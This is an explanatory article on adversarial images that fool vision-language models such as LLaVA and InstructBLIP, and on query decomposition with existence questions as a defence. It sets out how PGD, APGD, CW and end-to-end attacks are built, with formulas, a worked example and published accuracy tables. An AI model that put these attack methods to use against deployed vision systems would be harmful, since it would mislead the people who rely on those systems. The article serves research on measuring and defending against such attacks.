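# Existence questions as a defence against adversarial images in vision-language models, and their effect on clean accuracy

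## What are adversarial images and existence questions?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, classify them and answer questions about them. An adversarial image has small, deliberate changes to its pixels, often too faint for a person to see, that can make a VLM misname what the image shows. Many defences retrain the model or clean the image before the model reads it. One proposal that needs less computation changes only the question. The user asks an existence question, which is a yes-or-no question about one named thing, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", instead of asking what the image shows.

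### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes a photograph through an image encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. It cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Liu and colleagues write the two steps as Z = g(x) and H = W·Z, where x is the image, g the encoder, W a matrix learned in training and H the resulting sequence of "visual tokens". The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its squares are 14 pixels wide, so each image yields 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, the count that *Script* (2025) gives.

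The third part is a language model, Vicuna. It takes the visual tokens and the words of the question as input and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" gives a measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

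In LLaVA, the question enters only at this last stage. The model answers every question about an image from the same 576 visual tokens, so an attack that corrupts those tokens corrupts the evidence for every answer. Some other VLMs use the question earlier. In InstructBLIP, the module between the image encoder and the language model also reads the prompt, as *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) explains, so the visual tokens change with the question. The image encoder's output still doesn't depend on the question.

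### How an attacker builds an adversarial image

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a small number to add to each pixel value, that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ; t), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, t the prompt, f the model and y the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget that caps it. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

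This attack is untargeted because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and minimises the loss for that answer instead (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*).

The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. When the largest change to any pixel value is capped, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the same fixed step. It then projects the result, pulling any value that has left the permitted range back into it.

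An attack with a step of 2 and a budget of 8 might start with three pixel values of 100, 180 and 254, whose gradients are +0.9, −0.01 and +0.4. The first step changes the values to 102, 178 and 256, and the projection lowers the third to 255, the maximum pixel value. The second value moves as far as the first despite its tiny gradient. If the signs of the gradients stay the same, the first two values reach 108 and 172 after four steps. A fifth step would take them to 110 and 170, which is outside the budget, so the projection moves them back. A real attack does this for every colour value in the image at once and recomputes the gradient at each step.

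Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) first proposed existence questions as a defence in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD for 20 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, and also used two related attacks. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), starts with large steps, halves them when the loss isn't rising enough, and resumes from the best image found so far. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the sum of the perturbation's overall size and the margin by which the correct class beats its nearest rival. Because it minimises the overall size instead of capping the change to each pixel, it tends to find fainter changes.

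### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, and only a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, can compute them directly. An attacker without the weights can use a transfer attack, which means building the image against a different, open model and hoping it also fools the target. This works often enough to matter. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which images optimised against openly available encoders caused Google's Bard, a closed product, to describe them wrongly. In 36 of the 65 works whose experiments they tabulate, the attacker is assumed to have no access to the model's internals, and in 16 the attacker is assumed to have full access.

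Attacks also differ in how much of the VLM they use. An encoder-only attack computes the gradient on the image encoder and ignores the language model. With CLIP, the attacker compares the image with sentences such as "a photo of a sheep", one per class, and changes the image so that it matches the correct one less closely. The formula therefore doesn't include the user's prompt t. Cui and colleagues built all their adversarial images this way, partly because attacking a whole VLM takes far more computation.

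An end-to-end attack computes the gradient from the answer text back through the language model to the pixels, so the attacker can tune the image to a particular question. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such attacks on LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Its average accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 54.55% to 12.48% under APGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A stronger version, which tried attacking several correct answers and then attacked the images that had withstood the first attempts again, reduced accuracy to zero.

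The most important distinction in judging a defence is whether it was tested with fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed attack creates images using the undefended model, and researchers then test the defended model on them. An adaptive attack targets the complete defended system. Published defences often turn out to be weaker than reported when tested with better attacks. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other methods and tested more than 50 models from 35 papers on robust image classifiers. In all but one case, they found lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, even though they did not tailor their attacks to each defence. If a defence works by rewording the question, testing it only with an encoder-only attack provides particularly weak evidence, because the attacker never optimised the images against any question.

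### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images on which the model answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right on adversarial images, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget used. Malik and colleagues' two results, 12.48% and zero, differ even though the model and budget were the same. Robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

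Papers report the fall from one figure to the other either in percentage points, which is the first accuracy minus the second, or as a relative drop, which is that difference divided by the first accuracy. The two measures can rank the same results differently. Cui and colleagues print relative drops in brackets beside their results. The table gives three of their PGD results, two for LLaVA and one for InstructBLIP. COCO and ImageNet are large public collections of labelled photographs, and POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about photographs.

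| Model and task | Before attack | After attack | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, naming the object, COCO | 87.51% | 48.25% | 39.26 | 45% |
| LLaVA, naming the object, ImageNet | 28.10% | 10.34% | 17.76 | 63% |
| InstructBLIP, yes-or-no questions, POPE (budget 0.2) | 82.83% | 52.20% | 30.63 | 37% |

LLaVA lost more than twice as many points on COCO as on ImageNet, but its relative drop was larger on ImageNet, where its starting score was lower.

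The relative drop in the last row is the smallest, but it understates the attack's effect because random guessing scores higher on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would reach 50% accuracy when there are as many true yeses as noes, compared with 5% for a choice among 20 equally likely classes. InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE fell from almost 33 points above chance to 2 points above it. The attack, which used a budget large enough for a person to see the changes, removed nearly everything the model could tell from the image.

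### Where defences stand

VLMs remain easy to fool. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that defences often lag behind attacks. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares several defences for CLIP on its own, against a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, one eighth of the usual 8/255. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0%. TeCoA, which retrains the encoder on adversarial images, raised robust accuracy to 38.4% but cut clean accuracy to 62.1%. Retraining often reduces clean accuracy in this way. COLA, which adjusts the encoded image and text without retraining, reached 77.2% robust and 87.9% clean accuracy.

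Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than either, but there is less evidence that it works. Malik and colleagues tried prompts that warned the model of possible tampering, and prompts that began with random strings or sentences. These gave ordinary LLaVA only marginal gains against their stronger end-to-end attack. Unlike an existence question, none of these prompts changed what the user was asking.

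### Existence questions and POPE

Existence questions were first used to measure errors on ordinary images. VLMs sometimes mention objects that are absent from a picture, which is called object hallucination. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to measure it. POPE consists of six questions about each of 500 photographs from COCO, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present, and half name one that is absent.

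POPE has three versions, which differ in how they pick the absent objects. The random version picks them at random, and the popular version uses objects that are common across the dataset. The "adversarial" version uses objects that tend to appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a scene with a snowboard. Despite its name, this version uses unaltered photographs and involves no attack.

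Because the correct answers are evenly split between yes and no, a model that always says yes gets only half of them right. On the adversarial version, Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA answered yes 99.1% of the time and scored 50.77%. Another early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes every time and scored 50%. This tendency, called yes-bias, has since become much weaker in LLaVA. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on the same kind of questions and found that it answered yes 45.2% of the time and got 2,492 out of 3,000 right.

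The usual way to classify an image with a vision-language model is to ask an open question. Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA "What is the main object in this image?" and requested a single word or phrase. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a sheep, the model has to produce the name from visual tokens that the attack has damaged. It may also give a name that isn't one of the class labels, such as "lamb", so the researchers had to match each reply to the nearest label. The existence question "Is there a sheep in this image?" supplies the name in undamaged text, and the model only has to choose between yes and no.

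A single yes does not classify the photograph, though, because the model might also say yes to a goat. The proposed defence, query decomposition, therefore asks about every candidate class and picks the one with the most confident yes. The result depends on how confidence is measured, which is easy to get wrong. LLaVA's vocabulary has several entries for "yes" and "no", with and without a capital letter or a leading space. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared the scores of two lower-case entries that the model never produces in this setting, the share of yeses rose from 45.2% to 76.0% and the number of correct answers fell from 2,492 to 2,096, even though the model and photographs were the same.

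## Why does the wording of a question change the effect of an adversarial image?

The idea of defending a model by changing the question came from a finding by Cui and colleagues. When they attacked only the image encoder, VLMs described pictures badly but still answered many specific questions about them correctly. In one example, the attack altered a photograph of two sheep so that the encoder matched it less closely with the text "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA described the altered image as a group of people sitting in a tub and, when asked what animal it showed, answered "None". It still answered correctly that the scene was outdoors and included a tree.

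Three things could produce this pattern. The attack might miss the parts of the image that the question is about. The language model might answer from the text of the prompt and barely use the image. Or the attacker might have fitted the image to one prompt, so that the effect fades when the prompt changes. Existence questions would be a much weaker defence under some of these explanations than under others.

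### Captions collapse while many answers survive

Cui and colleagues scored captions by retrieval. A model wrote a short caption for a COCO photograph, and a text encoder compared it with all the captions in the dataset. The caption counted as correct if the closest match was one that people had written for that photograph. The researchers also used general questions about photographs (VQA v2), questions about writing that appears in photographs (TextVQA), and multiple-choice science questions with pictures (ScienceQA). They ran each attack at the usual budget of 8/255 and at a "strong" budget of 0.2 (51/255).

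The table gives LLaVA's results under PGD. The last two columns show how often the image encoder alone matched the image with the right label or caption.

| Task | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 8/255 | LLaVA, 0.2 | Encoder, clean | Encoder, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 36.58% | 13.10% | 3.76% | 63.32% | 0.48% |
| VQA v2 | 78.43% | 64.38% | 51.22% | 89.21% | 6.56% |
| TextVQA | 62.14% | 51.44% | 40.27% | 69.32% | 0.41% |
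| ScienceQA | 71.59% | 68.77% | 64.75% | 42.92% | 0.92% |

LLaVA lost nine tenths of its caption accuracy under the strong attack. InstructBLIP did worse, falling from 37.82% to 1.90% at the smaller budget, so its language model did not reduce the damage. On ScienceQA, by contrast, LLaVA lost less than 7 percentage points under the strong attack, while its encoder's accuracy fell from 42.92% to 0.92%.

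That contrast is less striking than it looks because the two figures measure different tasks. The encoder had to pick one caption from a large collection, where guessing almost never works, while a multiple-choice question has only a few options. Cui and colleagues also write that the encoders fell below 1% on ScienceQA at the 8/255 budget, but they report 10.08% for LLaVA's encoder under PGD at that budget, and figures below 1% only for the strong attacks.

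### Questions about something the attack did not target

For VQA v2, Cui and colleagues aimed each attack at the main object in the photograph. They grouped LLaVA's accuracy losses under APGD by the opening words of the question. Questions that began with words like "what animal", "what room" or "what color" lost the most accuracy, and questions that began with "is", "has" or "can" lost much less. They found the same pattern in InstructBLIP and in BLIP2-T5, a related model with a different language model. They concluded that VLMs are robust when a question is about something other than the target of the attack.

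The format of the questions explains part of this. Most questions that begin with "is" have a yes-or-no answer, which is much easier to guess than a colour. The scoring is also forgiving, because VQA v2 compares each reply with the answers of ten people, who don't always agree. When asked "Is the giraffe a baby?", LLaVA answered "Yes" for a clean photograph of giraffes and "No" for the adversarial version, and Cui and colleagues marked both as correct.

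A less obvious reason is that the attack targeted a vector that LLaVA doesn't use. CLIP produces one vector for each square of the image, plus a class token, which is a single vector that summarises the whole image. CLIP compares the class token with text, but LLaVA uses the vectors for the squares. An attack on the match between image and text therefore damages LLaVA's input only as a side effect.

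An attack can reduce the encoder's accuracy to nearly zero without destroying the information LLaVA uses. Under the strong CW attack, CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in COCO photographs fell from 89.21% to 0.04%, but LLaVA still named the object 77.10% of the time, compared with 87.51% on clean images. The researchers asked LLaVA the open question about the object they had attacked, and the prompt contained no hint of the answer.

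In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared attacking the class token with attacking the vectors for the squares directly. They calculated that, if both attacks change their own target by the same amount, the attack on the class token has at most about 3/√n times the effect on the language model's input, where n is the number of squares. That limit is about 0.19 for an image of 256 squares and 0.125 for the 576 squares of LLaVA-1.5. The assumption of equal changes is strong, but their measurements also showed that attacks on the class token changed the language model's input much less.

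Mei and colleagues' own attack turns the vectors for the squares as far as possible from their original direction, and needs no label, caption or question. With budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, it cut captioning performance by 94.5% and question answering by 75.7%. In the earlier experiments, PGD at 8/255 had cut LLaVA's accuracy by only 18% on VQA v2 and 17% on TextVQA. The comparison isn't exact, since Mei and colleagues ran their attack for 100 steps instead of 20. Still, their attack reduced question-answering performance about four times as much with at most half the budget, so much of the resilience in the earlier results probably came from where the earlier attack was aimed.

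### Answers that come from the text

Some questions contain enough information to be answered without the picture. Given an adversarial photograph of cows in a barn, LLaVA described a row of colourful wooden benches, but it answered "Resting" when asked "Why is the cow laying down?" The question already included the facts that there was a cow and that it was lying down. Cui and colleagues suggest that this also explains the results on ScienceQA, where the text alone is often sufficient.

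BLIP2-T5's answers about the giraffes are a clearer case. It described the adversarial image as an abstract circular pattern, and answered "octopus" when the researchers asked what the animals were. But when they asked "How many giraffes are there?", it correctly answered "there are two giraffes". The word "giraffes" came from the question, and two is an easy number to guess. LLaVA, given an image attacked through its own encoder, answered "0" to the same question.

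The simplest way to measure this effect would be to ask the same questions with no image, or with an unrelated one. Cui and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show what share of the correct answers on ScienceQA and VQA v2 depended on the image.

To test the effect of putting more information about the right answer in the prompt, the researchers had LLaVA write a one-sentence description of each COCO class. They then added the description of the correct class to the prompt and again asked for the main object in the image. LLaVA's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 48.25% to 73.62%. The APGD results, which cover all three models, are more revealing.

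| Model | Correct description in prompt | Clean | APGD, 8/255 | APGD, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 87.51% | 52.06% | 8.11% |
| LLaVA | Yes | 93.74% | 72.61% | 37.65% |
| BLIP2-T5 | No | 86.47% | 31.39% | 2.37% |
| BLIP2-T5 | Yes | 97.67% | 87.29% | 98.43% |
| InstructBLIP | No | 89.89% | 22.35% | 2.18% |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 88.94% | 68.74% | 89.22% |

With the description in the prompt, BLIP2-T5 scored higher under the strong attack than on clean images. InstructBLIP did too, by a smaller margin, and both models scored much lower under the weaker attack. If the models had been using the image, more damage to it should have lowered their accuracy.

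The likely reason is that the prompt contained the answer. In the sheep example, the added sentence began "Sheep have a head with two large, curved horns", and LLaVA identified the animal as a sheep. A model could get this right by copying a word from the prompt. At 8/255, the image still carried misleading evidence that competed with the text. Cui and colleagues suspect that the strong attack left BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP with nothing usable in the image, so the models repeated the object named in the description.

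LLaVA's accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, so the image still affected its answers, but this doesn't show that the description helped it interpret the damaged image. The experiment lacked a control in which the prompt described a wrong class. If LLaVA answered "goat" when given a description of goats and an image of something else, the gain from the correct description would show only that the model follows its prompt. Query decomposition doesn't reveal the correct answer in this way, because it pairs every candidate class with its own description.

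### Images fitted to one prompt

Changing the prompt can matter much more when the attack is end-to-end and tuned to one prompt. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked two versions of LLaVA, whose language models have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples per dataset, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of APGD.

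The original captioning prompt was "Provide a short caption for this image." The researchers put four texts in front of it: a statement that the image was adversarial, a statement that it might be, a random string of 50 characters, and an irrelevant sentence about clouds over an ancient city. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption agrees with human-written captions. The scores aren't percentages and can exceed 100.

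| Text added to the prompt | 7B, clean | 7B, APGD | 13B, clean | 13B, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.02 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 6.98 |
| Image is adversarial | 64.11 | 54.05 | 122.10 | 114.65 |
| Image might be adversarial | 112.78 | 91.46 | 125.28 | 113.54 |
| Random string | 120.90 | 94.61 | 120.49 | 111.69 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 120.72 | 111.13 |

For the smaller model, the random string raised the score from 12.54 to 94.61 without lowering its clean score. Telling the model that the image was adversarial helped less and cut its clean score almost in half. The larger model recovered most of its clean score with any of the four texts.

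Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to their inputs when they struggle to relate those inputs to each other. A simpler explanation is that the images were fitted to the original prompt. The researchers describe giving the adversarial images to LLaVA "along with different types of prompts", and do not report recomputing the attack for the new wording. A meaningless string worked at least as well as a warning on the smaller model and nearly as well on the larger one, so the warning's meaning was probably not responsible.

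The results for weaker attacks support this reading. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, so it can't fit an image closely to any prompt. With the original prompt, the larger model scored 106.40 under FGSM and 6.98 under APGD. With the random string in front, it scored 110.74 under FGSM and 111.69 under APGD. The string contained no information about the image, yet it removed the advantage APGD had gained from 99 extra steps of optimisation.

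The gains were smaller on questions from VQA v2. When a separate language model rewrote each question, the smaller LLaVA's accuracy under APGD rose from 26.73% to 48.84%, recovering about half of what the attack had removed, while its clean accuracy fell from 70.00% to 68.30%. For the larger model, robust accuracy rose from 33.56% to 54.77% and clean accuracy fell from 75.39% to 71.02%. Making the questions longer lowered clean accuracy more, by almost 13 points for the smaller model and almost 17 for the larger.

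In this part of the experiment, the researchers gave the warnings about possible tampering to the language model that rewrote the questions, not to LLaVA. They asked that model for a longer question with the same meaning, then gave the rewritten question to LLaVA. The gains, to about 50% for the smaller model, were close to those from plain rephrasing. A rephrased question still has the answer that the attack was designed to prevent, which may be why the attack carried over better here than with captions.

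Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. At a budget of 4/255, the paper's tables list identical PGD scores for both sizes of LLaVA on all six tasks, which looks like a copying error. The large gains are consistent across models and prompts, but they apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the prompt will change. Similar prompts barely helped in the later tests by Malik and colleagues.

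Other researchers have measured the same weakness while studying attacks. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make models give one fixed answer to every prompt, and found that images built with a single prompt had a "highly limited" effect under others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, tested how much an attack depends on knowing the question. They attacked InstructBLIP with PGD at 8/255, using 32 photographs from VQA v2 with 50 questions each.

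InstructBLIP scored 78.00 out of 100 on the clean photographs. An attack that used one random question unrelated to the photograph lowered the score to 62.81, and an attack that used 25 such questions lowered it to 54.53. When the attack used the 50 questions that the researchers then asked, the score fell to 42.41, so knowing the questions let the attacker lower the score by about 12 points more than using 25 unrelated ones.

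Comparing scores by answer type also helps separate the effect of guessing from the effect of the question. In the attack on the questions actually asked, InstructBLIP's scores fell from 94.29 to 71.13 for yes-or-no answers, and from 66.98 to 17.56 for answers that were neither yes-or-no nor numbers. Yes-or-no answers held up better even after subtracting 50 points for guessing, with the model keeping 48% of its advantage over that baseline, compared with 26% of its score on the other answers. But 50 may be too low a baseline, because a model that has learned which answers are common can beat it without using the image.

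The protection an unfamiliar question gives also depends on which part of the model the attacker targets. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the output of the module between the image encoder and the language model, using a single unrelated question, InstructBLIP's score fell to 45.70, almost as low as the end-to-end attack got with all 50 of the right questions. Like the attack Mei and colleagues built, this one damages the language model's input instead of steering the model away from one particular answer, so changing the question gives little protection.

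### Existence questions about the attacked object

An attacker who wants a model to misclassify a sheep will attack the evidence for a sheep, and the answer to "Is there a sheep in this image?" depends on that evidence. This question therefore lacks the advantage of the question about the tree, which the attack was not aimed at. The text alone also can't identify the right class if the user asks the same question about every candidate. An attack fitted to another prompt might well fail against an existence question, but only until the attacker starts fitting attacks to existence questions too.

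Existence questions are not robust in themselves, as results on POPE, which tests them directly, show. Cui and colleagues had LLaVA write a one-sentence caption for each photograph and then altered the photograph to weaken its match with the caption. Under PGD, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 85.55% to 73.13% at 8/255 and to 58.97% at the strong budget. InstructBLIP fell from 82.83% to 64.57% and then to 52.20%, and BLIP2-T5 from 77.10% to 62.67% and then to 55.50%. The strong attack left all three models within 9 points of chance.

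Existence questions may still be more robust than open questions. The two can be compared by the share of its advantage over guessing that a model keeps under attack. On POPE, LLaVA scored 35.55 points above chance on clean images and 8.97 points above it under the strong attack, so it kept 25%. When the task was to name the main object in COCO photographs, chance was close to zero and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.51% to 22.58%, so it kept 26%. The shares for all three models under PGD are as follows.

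| Model | Naming the object, 8/255 | POPE, 8/255 | Naming the object, 0.2 | POPE, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 55% | 65% | 26% | 25% |
| BLIP2-T5 | 33% | 47% | 3% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP | 23% | 44% | 4% | 7% |

At 8/255, every model kept 10 to 21 percentage points more of its advantage on existence questions. This fits Cui and colleagues' suggestion that a class description may help the language model match an object with whatever evidence of it remains in the image. At the strong budget, the benefit disappeared for LLaVA and nearly disappeared for InstructBLIP, perhaps because little evidence was left to match.

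The comparison has weaknesses. The two tasks used different photographs, and one attack was aimed at a class label while the other was aimed at a whole caption. A caption may not mention every object that POPE asks about, which would make some existence questions easier. The attacks were also encoder-only, so they are a weak test of any change to the question.

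## How does query decomposition work, and what did its first test find?

Adding a description of the correct class to the prompt made LLaVA much more accurate on attacked photographs, but the user has to know the answer already to write that prompt. Cui and colleagues proposed query decomposition, a version of the idea that only requires the user to know which classes are possible.

### The procedure

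For an image x, the method has five steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate classes, such as sheep, goat and cow.
2. Write a one-sentence description of each class.
3. For each class c, give the model the image and a prompt that contains the description of c and asks whether c is in the image.
4. Read from the model's output a score, s_c(x), for how confidently it answers yes.
5. Return the class with the highest score.

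In symbols, the predicted class is

ŷ(x) = argmax s_c(x), over all classes c on the list

where "argmax" means the class that gives the largest score.

The model runs separately for each question, so its answer about goats can't affect its answer about sheep. Cui and colleagues concede that this may look like brute force, but note that the runs can happen in parallel. Every run uses the same visual tokens, so an attack affects every score. The method succeeds if the right class still has the highest score.

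Cui and colleagues don't give the wording of the existence questions they used in the test. The closest wording in the paper is a question from an earlier example, "Is there a tree in the image?" They describe the score only as the "highest confidence from the LLM's final projection head", which is the layer that computes the logits. They give no formula for it in the 2023 preprint, the version published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024, or the supplement.

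Several scores would fit that description:

- the logit for yes, z_yes
- the probability of yes among all entries in the vocabulary, exp(z_yes) / Σ exp(z_v), where the sum runs over every entry v
- the margin between yes and no, z_yes − z_no

These scores can pick different classes. Suppose that for sheep the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.38. For goat it gives 0.55 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.40 going to other openings, such as "There". The probability of yes is higher for sheep, but the margin is higher for goat, because yes is 11 times as likely as no, compared with about 1.6 times for sheep. If the model almost always starts with yes or no, the probability and the margin rank the classes in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. Anyone repeating the experiment still has to choose a score and decide which of the vocabulary's entries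 for yes and no to read.

### An invented example

The table shows made-up margins for a photograph of a sheep and five classes. The model answers yes when the margin is positive and no when it is negative.

| Class | Unaltered | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 4.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Goat | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cow | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Dog | −2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Bench | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 |

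On the unaltered photograph, the model answers yes to both sheep and goat. The margin is 4.0 for sheep and 1.0 for goat, which correspond to 98% and 73% probabilities of yes if yes and no are the only possible answers. The method returns sheep because it has the larger margin.

After the weaker attack, the model answers no to all five questions, and its probability of yes for sheep is only 38%. The method still returns sheep because the other four classes score lower. To defeat query decomposition, an attacker has to make another class score higher than sheep, not just turn the answer about sheep from yes to no.

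The stronger attack changes the order, and the method returns dog. It would have returned sheep if the list had contained only sheep and bench. An attack's success can therefore depend on the length of the list and which wrong classes are on it.

Cui and colleagues suggest that adding descriptions to prompts could help find illicit objects in manipulated images. A system that looks for a single kind of object would lose the benefit of ranking, since it has no other classes to compare, and would need a fixed score threshold instead. With a threshold of zero, even the weaker attack in the example would hide the sheep.

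### When a yes-bias changes the result

A model biased towards answering yes can still classify correctly if the bias is the same for every class. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the yes logit in every question. After the weaker attack, the five margins become 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.0. The model answers yes to sheep, goat and cow, which would lower its POPE score, but sheep still has the largest margin. The ranking is also unchanged if the score is the probability of yes, because adding b to the yes logit multiplies the odds of yes by e^b for every class.

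A bias that differs between classes can change the winner. If m_c is the margin without bias and b_c is the bias for class c, then class j overtakes class i when

b_j − b_i > m_i − m_j

Suppose the model has a bias of 3 towards yes for dog and none for the other classes. On the unaltered photograph, sheep leads dog by 6.5, so the bias doesn't change the result. After the weaker attack, sheep's lead without the bias is only 1.5, so the bias makes dog win by 1.0 to −0.5. A bias that never causes an error on clean images can cause one after an attack has narrowed the gaps between scores.

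LLaVA probably has some biases of this kind, because some class names appear far more often than others in its training data. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, counted how often each ImageNet class appears in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly named 82.7% of images from classes with more than 10,000 appearances, and 3.0% of images from classes with fewer than 10. The questions were open-ended, so these results don't measure yes-bias directly.

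Zhang and colleagues also tested a correction for biases towards particular names. They first scored each class name by the probability that LLaVA would generate it, then replaced this with

t · P(name | image, prompt) + (1 − t) · P(name | prompt)

When t is greater than 1, the second term subtracts part of the probability that the name would have without any image. The correction raised accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 35.3% to 47.6%.

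Cui and colleagues describe no such correction for query decomposition. Their class descriptions could also introduce a bias, since some may make a yes more likely regardless of the image. One could estimate the bias for each class by asking its question without an image.

### The experiment with 20 classes

Cui and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model, using the validation images of COCO and ImageNet. For each image, they drew 20 classes at random, always including the correct one. They compared the results with those of the plain prompt, which asks for the main object in a single word or phrase.

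The researchers used the same untargeted, encoder-only attacks as in their other tests. For PGD and APGD, "normal" in the table means 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, and "strong" means 40 steps with a budget of 0.2. CW's strength depends on a constant that sets the weight on misclassification relative to keeping the change small. The researchers set this constant to 20 with 50 steps for the normal setting, and to 100 with 75 steps for the strong setting. None of the attacks used the existence questions or the descriptions.

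The table gives the accuracy and relative drop for each method.

| Images | Query decomposition | Relative drop | Plain prompt | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, unaltered | 98.42% | | 87.51% | |
| COCO, PGD, normal | 65.30% | 34% | 48.25% | 45% |
| COCO, PGD, strong | 35.88% | 64% | 22.58% | 74% |
| COCO, APGD, normal | 66.98% | 32% | 52.06% | 41% |
| COCO, APGD, strong | 23.88% | 76% | 8.11% | 91% |
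| COCO, CW, normal | 95.27% | 3% | 80.64% | 8% |
| COCO, CW, strong | 93.68% | 5% | 77.10% | 12% |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 90.62% | | 28.10% | |
| ImageNet, PGD, normal | 58.52% | 35% | 10.34% | 63% |
| ImageNet, PGD, strong | 29.96% | 67% | 3.44% | 88% |
| ImageNet, APGD, normal | 57.26% | 37% | 11.46% | 59% |
| ImageNet, APGD, strong | 27.16% | 70% | 4.72% | 83% |
| ImageNet, CW, normal | 87.72% | 3% | 21.00% | 25% |
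| ImageNet, CW, strong | 86.94% | 4% | 19.44% | 31% |

Query decomposition scored higher than the plain prompt in every row, but it did not make LLaVA reliable under attack. With normal PGD, the model still got about a third of the COCO images and two fifths of the ImageNet images wrong. With strong APGD, it got about three quarters wrong on both. The CW results on COCO are little evidence of how well the defence works, because that attack lowered accuracy only slightly there even with the plain prompt.

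These differences are too large to be sampling error. Cui and colleagues don't report the number of images, but all 14 ImageNet scores in the table are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, as they would be with a sample of 5,000. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at most about 1.4 points.

On ImageNet under normal PGD, query decomposition lost more points than the plain prompt, 32.10 against 17.76, but its relative drop was smaller. Cui and colleagues describe its relative drops as mostly 10% smaller on COCO and 20% smaller on ImageNet. In their results, the relative drops differ by 5 to 15 percentage points on COCO and by 13 to 28 on ImageNet.

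Query decomposition still has an advantage after adjusting for guessing. Guessing would score 5% on a list of 20 classes, and about 1% or less on a full list. Under normal PGD, query decomposition kept 65% of its above-chance accuracy on COCO and 63% on ImageNet, while the plain prompt kept 54% and 37%. But the comparison is still unfair, because a short list also helps in ways other than making guessing easier.

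### A shorter list makes an easier task

LLaVA chose among 20 classes with query decomposition, but could answer anything with the plain prompt. Cui and colleagues matched each plain-prompt reply to the closest label on a longer list. For COCO, they took the labels from *Deep Hash Distillation for Image Retrieval* (2021), which uses 80 classes.

They don't say how many ImageNet labels they used, but it was probably the full 1,000, because LLaVA's encoder scored 71.47% on their clean images. That is close to the 74.8% Zhang and colleagues measured for the same kind of encoder with all 1,000 classes, and well below the 92.7% they measured with 100.

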